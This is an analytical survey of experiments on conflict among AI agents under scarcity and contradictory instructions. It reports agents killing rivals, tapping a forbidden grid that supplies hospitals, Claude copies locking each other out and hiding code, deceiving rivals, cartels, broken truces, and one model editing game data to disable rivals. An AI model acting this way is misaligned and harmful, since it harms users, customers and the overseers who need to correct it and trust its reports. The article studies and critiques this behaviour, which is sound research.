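The calculation assumes a rival that doesn't shoot back. To see what happens when it does, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents trained where food was plentiful and aggressive ones trained where it was scarce, and matched them against each other in every combination. Most of the settings that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. One motive for attacking is greed, since an attacker gets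 all the apples while a peaceful rival is out of the game. The other is fear, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, probably because tagging takes time now and only brings in apples later. When apples were very plentiful, though, even these agents didn't learn to attack. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to extra practice helping agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.

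Larger networks made the agents more aggressive. Walking to an apple is easy and hardly depends on the other agent, but hitting a moving rival is hard, and a larger network could learn it better. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together than alone. Hunting together is the harder skill there, and agents with larger networks did it more. In both games, greater capability helped agents with whichever was harder to carry out, conflict or cooperation. These networks were tiny (the default had two layers of 32 units), and it would be a stretch to apply the result directly to language models. Still, it is a reason to ask whether attacking or getting along takes more skill in any shared system.

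### Does excluding others save the resource?

In Gathering, apples grow back however greedily the agents pick them, whereas real resources such as fisheries can collapse. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind, built a version with 12 agents in which new apples grow only near existing ones, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four are nearby, 5% if three or four are, 1% if one or two are, and zero if none are. A patch that agents have picked bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. One hit from a beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, carries no direct reward or penalty.

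Learning went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 games, agents wandered more or less at random and slowly got better at finding apples. They saw no benefit in tagging and mostly stopped doing it. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. They then became too good at picking. By halfway through a game they had stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.
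3. After about 1,500 games, agents discovered that they could tag a rival to keep it from taking scarce apples. They went on to do so in situations of greater and greater abundance. As the fighting spread, the apples recovered, and the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

The fighting helped preserve the apples because it temporarily removed agents from the game, so fewer were picking at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues switched off the beam in a comparison run, agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

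Agents benefited when they could keep others away from food. In one experiment, only one of the 12 agents had a beam that could remove others. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested its apples sustainably, while the other 11 stripped the rest of the map of apples. The agent with the beam collected more than any of them. In another experiment, all the agents had beams, but walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was also richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. Learning first brought no such advantage when the regions had extra entrances or the map had no walls.

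Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging, no matter how many of the others tagged. The only Nash equilibrium was therefore for every agent to tag, although the group's total earnings were highest when seven agents didn't.

A single time-out is mild by the measure of agency used earlier, because an agent that loses 25 steps keeps about 78% of its agency. If the beam removed its target permanently, the apples would recover at least as well, but fewer agents would be left to eat them. A healthy resource is therefore no evidence that the agents sharing it coexist. With the beam switched off, all 12 agents stayed in play but ran out of food, and they would all have died if they had needed apples to live. Most groups of language-model agents also failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark cited in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

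Agents can divide up territory without fighting over it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, March 2026) returned to the Gathering game with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote a program that controlled all ten agents on a larger map, saw how it performed, and revised it three times. In some runs they saw only the average reward. In others they also saw measures of total harvest, equality, sustainability and peace, but were still told to maximise reward.

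In the examples of code that Gallego examined, a program written with reward alone gave each agent a strip of the map but also included an elaborate combat system, with rules for chasing wounded rivals. A program written with the extra measures assigned every cell to whichever agent could reach it soonest, and no agent ever fired. The combat code is surprising because ten copies of one program can't gain on average by shooting each other. Average harvests were almost the same with and without the extra measures (4.59 and 4.58 apples per step for Gemini, 3.53 and 3.47 for Claude), so reward alone gave the models little reason to remove the combat code.

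A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to permanent disabling. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways of cheating in a related game in which apples grow only if agents clean a river. Each agent's program could change the game's internal data, and one of the model's five attacks used this to set rivals' time-outs to infinity. Against simple opponents, this raised the attacker's harvest from 17 apples to 103. Those opponents never cleaned the river, so the attacker lost no help by removing them. The model had been asked to cheat, so the result is little evidence of its inclinations. It does show that the 25-step limit on time-outs depends on agents being unable to edit it.

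### Language models with nothing to eat

The DeepMind agents learned aggression over millions of steps of practice. A language model is trained on text about fighting, sharing and starvation, so it may already have tendencies of its own before it makes its first move. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for such tendencies using an adapted version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for food on a grid.

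The grid here has 30x30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and creating offspring uses 150. An agent that finds an energy source gains 50, and one that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages and give energy to others nearby. They can also attack a nearby agent, which kills it and transfers its energy to the attacker. The instructions describe these rules but give the agents no goal, not even survival.

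With food on the grid and up to 60 agents, most models didn't attack. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shared a lot and attacked occasionally, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash also attacked at times. Masumori and Ikegami then ran a much harsher test, in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. The percentages give the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy.

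| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, as a "game" | Shared, as a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

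Some agents explained why they attacked. One noted that its neighbour hadn't answered an earlier message, reasoned that attacking might be the only way to survive, then apologised and attacked. Another attacked after its neighbour had attacked first. In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

Nothing the agents did could have kept both alive. An agent with 20 units lasts about 20 steps if it stays still and about 10 if it keeps moving. Killing the other agent immediately roughly doubles that time. Together, the two agents' 40 units provide about 40 steps of life if neither moves, and attacking or sharing only changes who gets them. But the agents had no way to know they couldn't both survive. They saw only the cells around them, and the standing instructions mentioned energy sources on the grid, so an attacker could reasonably hope to find food with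 the extra time.

The test therefore measures what agents do when they have reason to think that only one of them can last. It doesn't measure whether they destroy a coexistence they could have kept, because coexistence was not possible.

### What six trials can show

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but their figures imply six per model and wording. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing fit six trials. For example, Claude-Sonnet-4 shared 0.333 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what one trial with two gifts and five with none would produce. Twelve trials couldn't produce those two figures. So the 83.3% for GPT-4o is five trials out of six, the 50% for each Gemini model is three, and the 16.7% after the drop is one.

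Attack rates based on only six trials are very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%, three attacks with a rate from 12% to 88%, and no attacks with a rate as high as 46%. The table therefore can't show that GPT-4o is more aggressive than Gemini-2.5-Pro, or that Claude-Sonnet-4 would never attack.

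GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% is suggestive at best. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 8% of the time. GPT-4o was also one of eight models, any of which could have shown a striking change by chance.

The evidence for differences between models is stronger. Three of the eight models account for all 11 default trials with an attack, and the other five had none in 30 trials combined. The gap between GPT-4o and any one of those five would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because GPT-4o was chosen as the most aggressive model after the results were known, but it would be surprising if all eight had the same tendency to attack.

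The paper's broader reading is harder to accept. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival instincts, and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim doesn't fit their own table, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as the larger one. (Their text also says that this model stopped attacking under the default wording, but the table has it the other way round.)

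A survival instinct should also show up in other dangerous situations, but another of their experiments casts doubt on whether it does. They told single agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond lethal poison. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which attacked in half of its food trials, went into the poison every time. Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked, but obeyed the order to cross the poison in only a third of the trials. GPT-4o looked after itself in both tests. These figures are also shaky because there were so few trials, but they don't look like the result of one instinct that varies in strength between models. A model's willingness to kill for energy may be a separate trait from its reluctance to die for a task.

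Even if the word "game" did change the models' behaviour, it's unclear why. Masumori and Ikegami argue that if GPT-4o had merely been playing a role, calling the setting a game should not have made it gentler, so its attacks under the default wording may reflect a genuine drive to survive. This argument has some force, but a drive that one sentence can mostly remove isn't very robust. The sentence also seems to have changed more than aggression, since GPT-4o-mini went from never sharing to sharing in half of its trials. A simpler explanation is that each model continues the kind of story its instructions suggest. However, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary runs when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack".

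The study can't isolate the effect of scarcity because the two-agent test always had zero food, with no matching test where food was plentiful. GPT-4o also attacked in the larger simulation, which did have food, but that simulation also had dozens of agents, offspring and a much longer run.

### Varying the food supply

No one seems to have repeated the two-agent test with 2026 models. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a newer Sugarscape with 100 language-model agents that need both sugar and spice to live, but it tests whether they keep their promises when they trade. Several other experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the food supply, let agents hurt each other, or do both.

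The closest example is the Survival Arena, described in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, March 2026). Sixteen agents, all running the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, live on a 9x9 grid and can gather food, trade or attack. An attack damages its target but doesn't necessarily kill it. Every agent must consume food each turn or die, and Pasichnyk varied the amount required while holding the supply constant. Eight sources each produce 3 units a turn, or 24 in total, so dividing 24 by the amount each agent needs per turn gives the largest number of agents the food could support indefinitely.

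| Upkeep per turn | Agents the food could support | Survivors | Attacks | Trades | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 12 | 3 | 76 | 11 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 4 | 85 | 12 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 63 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 29 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 39 | 16 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

Pasichnyk focuses on the peak in trade at an upkeep of 5, which is based on a single run. The number of survivors matters more for coexistence. Even at the lowest upkeep, there wasn't enough food for all 16 agents, so what Pasichnyk calls low pressure was still a shortage. But there was enough for 12, and only three or four survived, so far more agents died than the shortage required. Some will have starved and others will have died in attacks, but the totals don't separate the two.

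The number of attacks falls as food gets scarcer, mostly because agents that have died can no longer attack. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12 or 13% at an upkeep of 2 to 9% at an upkeep of 7. More hunger didn't bring more aggression per agent, which is roughly what the calculation for Gathering would predict once food is too scarce for everyone. Most settings were run only once, so this is weak evidence at best.

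Another run had no attacks. The upkeep was again 2, but agents could reproduce, with half of them proposing and the other half choosing whom to accept. Pasichnyk suggests that agents saw no point in attacking potential mates. The run also used a smaller grid and a different version of the program, and it let agents send messages, so any of these differences could be the reason.

*TerraLingua*, also from March 2026, offers evidence that abundant food doesn't always prevent aggression. Its agents ran on an open model from early 2025, could steal each other's energy, and left written notes on the grid for others to read. Another AI model read the logs and labelled what each agent had done. Aggression was rare in every condition, but agents with abundant food averaged 0.093 incidents each, more than in most of the conditions with scarce food. However, the agents with abundant food also had a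 longer memory, which could have changed their behaviour by itself. The highest figure, 0.12, came from a condition with scarce food in which agents couldn't read each other's notes. Other scarce conditions had less aggression, so the lack of shared notes may have mattered more than hunger. Anthropic's coding agents with conflicting instructions also started fighting without any shortage.

### Model, instructions and hunger

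*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, September 2025) compares models under scarcity more cleanly, though the victims are people. It puts four copies of the same model in a 13-turn simulation where each agent uses 1 unit of power per turn. An agent can draw from a shared battery, give power to another agent, or tap a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The 570 runs covered 11 models at three levels of supply.

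Scarcity substantially raised the number of violations in nearly half the models and made little difference to the rest. Some models almost never used the forbidden grid, even when they were about to run out of power, while others used it up to 36 times in one simulation despite having enough power to survive. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the model sets a baseline and scarcity shifts it for some models. This pattern probably applies to agents disabling each other, since the same agents faced the same choice with only the supply changed, but the figures don't, because an agent that spares hospitals might not spare a rival program.

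They also found that agents can fail to coexist without attacking each other. In the scarcest setting, the shared battery held enough for all four agents to survive if each took 2.5 units. But the models that obeyed the rules survived only about half the time, because agents hardly ever gave each other power.

Models differ in how often they choose conflict even when food is not at stake. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (May 2026), four models played 320 games that could end in war. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, more than any other model. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, and letting the agents communicate reduced this to 42.5%. When agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. An agent in the Sugarscape test with 20 units and no food in sight also faces a foreseeable end. Some of its apparent response to hunger may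 therefore be a response to having no future in which the other agent could return a favour or take revenge.

An agent's instructions can matter as much as the model it runs on. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated hunter-gatherers who could share food, hunt together, rob or fight. They told each agent how widely to care about others, from only itself to everyone in the group. The selfish agents did badly, partly because they turned on each other. Agents that cared about the whole group, or about those who helped them in return, survived most consistently. Zhou and colleagues note that individual agents were following their assigned morality, so when a selfish agent robs its neighbour in a famine, this is evidence about the effect of the instruction at least as much as the effect of the famine.

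The most recent experiment, from July 2026, changes only the goal. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models a limited supply of energy, which they use up whenever they produce text. Producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) takes more energy for larger models, with 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents gain energy by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that reaches zero shuts down, but another can revive it by donating energy. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own energy in one set of runs and the group's total energy in the other.

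With the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others, sometimes so much that they shut down themselves. With the selfish goal, the three smallest models still stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run of the basic version, so competing for energy didn't by itself stop them from surviving together. Hansen and colleagues also tried halving the number of available questions, and separately gave agents a way to sabotage each other that used little energy. The agents rarely used it, though in the competitive runs some gave others self-serving advice. No variant combined the two changes, so agents that could sabotage each other always had the full supply of questions.

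## Three coding agents with incompatible instructions on one server

In an experiment that Anthropic calls a "turf war", three copies of the same Claude model ended up fighting. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of a web service that its users don't see, written in the programming language Python. Anthropic told each copy to move this backend to a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up running the live service, so at most one agent could finish its task. Nothing the agents needed was running short, so scarcity can't explain the fighting.

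Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours. The Korean news report *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026) lists the six models as Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

### How a colleague came to look like a saboteur

Each agent was only doing what its user had asked. An agent would deploy its new version and soon find that something had replaced it. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), a Chinese news report, all three agents concluded that somebody was making trouble on purpose. Anthropic saw the same reaction in every model it tested.

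An agent can easily make this mistake if it hasn't thought of the right explanation. In an invented example, an agent considers two explanations for its work vanishing. It initially thinks a technical glitch is 99% likely and a saboteur 1% likely. A glitch would have a 10% chance of wiping out each attempt, and a saboteur would wipe out every attempt. After three lost attempts in a row, the probability of a saboteur rises to 91%.

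If the agent also allows, from the start, a 10% chance that a colleague with different instructions keeps putting another version live, the same three losses raise that chance to 90% and leave only a 9% chance of a saboteur. Repeated losses make a glitch very unlikely, so an agent that never considers a colleague will blame a saboteur. But the losses aren't evidence for a saboteur over a colleague, since both would replace the agent's work every time.

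Each agent then defended its work, and its defences looked like attacks to the other two. The agents stopped each other's processes, locked each other's accounts, and disguised their own code so that rivals wouldn't remove it. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive. By that stage, an agent that believed it was under attack was right, although none of them had started out hostile.

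Mistaking colleagues for saboteurs isn't the only cause of the conflict, though. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the other two out and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against "an infinite deploy war" that would leave the service unusable. So it had at least considered that the others might be colleagues and was still tempted to lock them out. Agents that recognize each other as colleagues still have incompatible instructions, but they can try to end the conflict by comparing those instructions and asking whoever gave them, which there is little point in doing with a saboteur.

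### Four ways for a run to end

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out of the shared server.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents give up and refuse to take part any further.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other mechanism.
- **Unsettled:** none of these has happened when the four hours are up.

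Only force disables an agent, and even then not completely. A locked-out agent can still write code on its own virtual machine, but it can do almost none of its task, which is entirely about the shared server. Passive agents keep their access but don't use it. In an unsettled run, all the agents may still have access while none makes lasting progress, much like the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue.

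The older models did worst. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of runs with Opus 4.6 ended by force. That fits Anthropic's own description, in which most runs with these two models ended by force or never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61% by force, many of the rest unsettled |
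| Opus 4.6 | 60% by force, many of the rest unsettled |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then a truce |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 5 | Apparently the second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% truce, mostly within two hours, in some runs after force |

With 120 runs per model, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the older models and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, failing in only two or three, whereas Sonnet 4.6 ended about 73 by force. But all 720 runs used the same conflict on the same kind of server. The percentages are fairly precise for that situation, and nobody knows how much they would differ in another.

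The 98% also includes some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs in which one agent locked the others out, later reversed this, and then joined them in a truce. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) notes that these runs count as truces because of how they ended. A run in which an agent lost access for an hour early on would therefore count the same as one in which no agent was ever attacked.

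If coexistence means that every agent stays above its floor from some moment on, the agents in those runs coexisted only after the attacker had restored the others. The others could do little to bring that about. They depended on the attacker deciding to restore them and on the damage being reversible. If the attacker had destroyed the only copy of something they needed, it could not have restored them, even if it later apologized.

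### Apologies, repairs and a request for a human

Many of the truces followed similar steps. The agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left apologies in text files or in the notes that accompany code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program from them.

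Once the agent recognised that the conflict came from incompatible instructions, it had no reason to defend itself, and removing the code let the others use the server again. But the three instructions still contradicted each other, and no agent had the authority to change another's, so it was important to ask a human to step in.

A truce like this requires some trust, because a program that one agent has hidden well is hard for the others to find. An agent's own account of what it has done may not be enough. Hyrax cites an April 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview's reasoning diverged from its reported output in 65% of the runs where it continued a course of sabotage. The agents on Anthropic's server didn't have to rely entirely on each other's word, because the administrator rights that had made the attacks possible also let them inspect the machine.

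### Losing a tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each of the three languages, and the winner kept the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed the tournament. Its reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win, and it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing one that favoured Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gracefully gave up their tasks.

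On the definition used here, those two agents kept their agency, because they chose to give up their tasks and could still resume them. If the TypeScript agent's user repeats the instruction the morning after the tournament, the agent can start again immediately, whereas after a lockout it couldn't log in. That would change if the losers also handed over their access to the code.

Yielding every time would be different. The agent would keep its account but could reach only the goals that no other agent opposed. The same concern applies to the runs that ended in passivity. If an agent stopped because a rival undid everything it tried, it kept its access, but the rival got the same result as if it had locked the agent out. Whether yielding is harmless therefore depends on how often the same agent yields and on what would have happened if it had refused.

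*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* complains instead, on the users' behalf, that two of the three didn't get what they had asked for, even though the truce succeeded. This is slightly unfair, since no outcome could have satisfied more than one of them. A better complaint is that the agents shouldn't have made the choice themselves. They picked a language by its performance, but a user might want TypeScript because the company's programmers know it. As 송 notes, the agents had already departed from their users' requests when they agreed to step back if they lost. If agents end a truce by asking a human to choose, the decision stays with people who know why they wanted each language.

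The peace after the tournament is also strange, because the losers had a reason to break it. Suppose each agent cares only about its own task, which is worth 1 if its language wins and 0 otherwise. Before a fair contest among three, each agent can expect 1/3, which is better than a war that nobody wins. After the contest, the losers have 0, so even a small chance of winning by force would be an improvement. Agents that cared only about their tasks would have gone back to fighting, at least if fighting carried little risk.

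So the agents that conceded must have been giving weight to something else, perhaps to keeping an agreement or avoiding further damage. That is good news about Mythos 5's character, but coexistence that depends on character isn't stable in the strict sense that no agent would gain by ending it. The runs also lasted only four hours, and a losing agent that kept its word for that long might not keep it for a week, especially if its user kept asking for the TypeScript version.

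### Thinking about others, and knowing when to stop

Anthropic suspects that two things help agents settle a conflict by themselves. The first is consistently considering what the other agents want and how they will react. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating in the name of their instructions because they repeatedly failed to do this. The second is judging when to stop and defer to a human, which is hard to combine with the persistence people want from an agent working unsupervised.

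The explanation based on thoughtfulness is plausible but close to circular, because much of the evidence that a model considered the other agents' goals is that it made peace with them. A separate measure of thoughtfulness would help, and two other Anthropic experiments come close to providing one. In the first, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. In the second, groups of four had to find the right answer when only some members knew the decisive facts.

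Mythos 5 did best in both. Its accuracy stayed at about 85% as the bad scout lied more, and its groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. This fits the idea that Mythos 5 is unusually good at thinking about other agents. Sonnet 5 fits less well, because it seems to have come second in truces, yet the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% with the lying scout, and groups running any model other than Mythos 5 chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time. Judging whether to believe another agent and working out what it wants may be different skills.

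Thinking about other agents can also make an agent a better opponent. The Rust agent had to understand its rivals quite well to find a contest that they would accept and that it would probably win. Dafoe and colleagues had warned of this in general terms, writing that understanding an agent partly means knowing its weak points.

A direct test would be to tell the agents at the start that two others have different instructions. If the older models fight because they fail to consider other agents' goals, this should help them most. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it would. The paper studied agents working for different users on everyday jobs such as a group food order. Blocking agents from placing the order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than simply running them again.

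Deferring to a human works only if all three agents stop and the request reaches someone who can answer it. If one agent stops to ask while the other two carry on, they gain control of the server. In a truce, all three stop together, so waiting doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. The older models' unsettled runs suggest that it's risky to leave this to the agents. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that the system itself halt the work and call a human whenever agents repeatedly overwrite each other, which would also protect an agent that stops from any that keep working.

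### Did the most capable model coordinate best?

Anthropic claims that the ability to coordinate is "orthogonal" to other capabilities, meaning that a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. Mythos 5 seems at first to be a counterexample. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5 was the most capable model the company had trained by June 2026 and had by far the best record of truces.

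The other models fit the claim better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes it as weaker overall than Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 appears to have reached truces more often. Anthropic notes that the two Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching any agreement, because a model that is better at carrying out its plans can also use force sooner. The Mythos models seem to have been good at both fighting and cooperating, while Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks got better at whichever of the two was harder to learn.

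A model's release date may predict whether it settles or uses force better than its capability does. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are from the same generation, used force at almost the same rate, although Opus is the more capable line. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 came later and did better, and the two newest models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, reached the most truces. A change in Anthropic's training over those months could explain this pattern if it made the models more willing to settle. With only six models, the pattern could also be a coincidence, and release date is hard to separate from capability because newer models tend to be more capable.

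The experiment supports the claim that capability isn't enough to bring about coordination, but not the stronger orthogonality claim that the two are unrelated. Anthropic's companion claim, that well-behaved individuals don't automatically make a well-behaved group, is better supported. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in the company's standard alignment tests, which mostly examine a model on its own, but better on the shared server.

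### Other agents, fewer rights, compatible goals

The three agents in each run were copies of the same model, so an agent inclined to offer a truce was dealing with two others inclined to accept it. Copies of Claude tend to act alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. This similarity probably helped Mythos 5 and hurt the older models, whose agents all escalated together. A Mythos 5 agent sharing a server with two Opus 4.6 agents might clean up its code and apologise but still be locked out.

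Problems between agents also occur with models other than Claude. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where agents shared something, such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When the agents shared a budget, appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped.

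Anthropic also gave every agent administrator rights on the shared server, without which they couldn't have locked each other's accounts. In a July 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat, which Hyrax cites, 65% of enterprises limited what their agents could do, though only 18% isolated their riskiest ones. Tighter permissions would probably have turned many of the lockouts into something milder, but they wouldn't have ended the conflict. Each agent needed the right to replace the live service to do its job, and that was enough for the agents to keep undoing each other's work.

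The goals conflicted only at the last step, choosing which version to run. The agents could have built three complete versions side by side, and the tournaments required versions to compare. All three agents could have succeeded if each user had asked for a finished version ready to switch on. There would have been no conflict if somebody had chosen one language beforehand.

Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, but gives no details of the case. The results therefore apply only to what happens once agents have received contradictory orders. The 120 runs per model do not measure how often agents receive such orders in practice.

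### Threats between rival vending businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending-machine businesses and try to make as much money as possible. The rivals can be models from different developers, and their conflict comes from competition rather than contradictory orders about a shared server. Claude lied to its rivals and threatened them in this simulation after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that Anthropic also blamed training specific to business. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

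Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) largely confirms this. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Successive models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that the training was responsible. Still, the developer identified a likely cause of hostility and removed it, and the hostility then disappeared.

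The improvement came with two drawbacks. Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models in Vending-Bench 2, the version without competitors, and it was more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. If the missing training also caused this vulnerability, Anthropic faces an awkward choice, because an agent that can't resist manipulation may end up controlled by whoever manipulates it.

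Even with the change, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that sabotaged their rivals on Anthropic's server, where it hid its programs before apologising. The change removed a cause of threats in a business game, but evidently not whatever leads an agent to attack when something keeps undoing its work.

Later models partly returned to the earlier behavior. Fable 5 has the same underlying network as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. In the first five runs that Andon Labs describes in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 started every cartel. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later reasoned that an agreement on prices could pass as "market stabilization". Five runs are few, but it's striking that essentially the same model made peace in 98% of the turf wars. Perhaps both results come from a readiness to make deals with rivals. Some of the deals on the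 server were bad for the users, and the vending cartels were bad for the customers.

An agent may agree to a truce and then break it. Opus 5, released later in the summer, set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

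## Simulated societies with rules and rulers

Without an authority to enforce it, a truce depends on the parties keeping to it, and some of the vending agents didn't. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and that they escape it by handing most of their freedom to a ruler strong enough to protect them. Researchers have tried rulers, votes and written laws on groups of language-model agents.

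### Nine agents and one ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents in a simulated farming world. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model even at the time. Each started with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. Farming produced a random amount of food between zero and the agent's units of land. An agent with 10 units of land grew 5 units of food on an average day of farming, five times what it needed for the day, so hunger alone can't explain much of the robbery that followed.

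An agent facing a robber could fight or submit. The stronger agent was more likely to win, but the agents' strengths were so similar that the strongest of nine would typically beat the weakest only about 64% of the time. Submitting permanently made the robber the agent's superior. A superior could take any amount of a subordinate's food or land without resistance, and was supposed to protect it from others. If a superior later submitted to another agent, all its subordinates came under that agent too.

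Under these rules, groups can merge but never split, so nine independent agents come under one ruler after eight submissions. As long as independent agents keep robbing each other and sometimes give in, they will end up with a single ruler. This happened in all four runs with the standard settings. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, it took until day 21.

Robbery then almost stopped. The averages below come from 85 runs with various settings.

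| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Most personality settings, such as how aggressive or greedy an agent was, made little difference, and so did having 5 or 15 agents instead of 9. Memory mattered more. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events, and those with shorter memories took longer to unite under a ruler, because an agent that forgets its defeats has no reason to give in. When agents remembered only the previous day, uniting took more than 90 days on average, and some groups apparently never did.

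Dai and colleagues also varied Top-p, a setting that can restrict a model to its more likely words. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, so submission seems to have depended on agents sometimes taking less likely actions.

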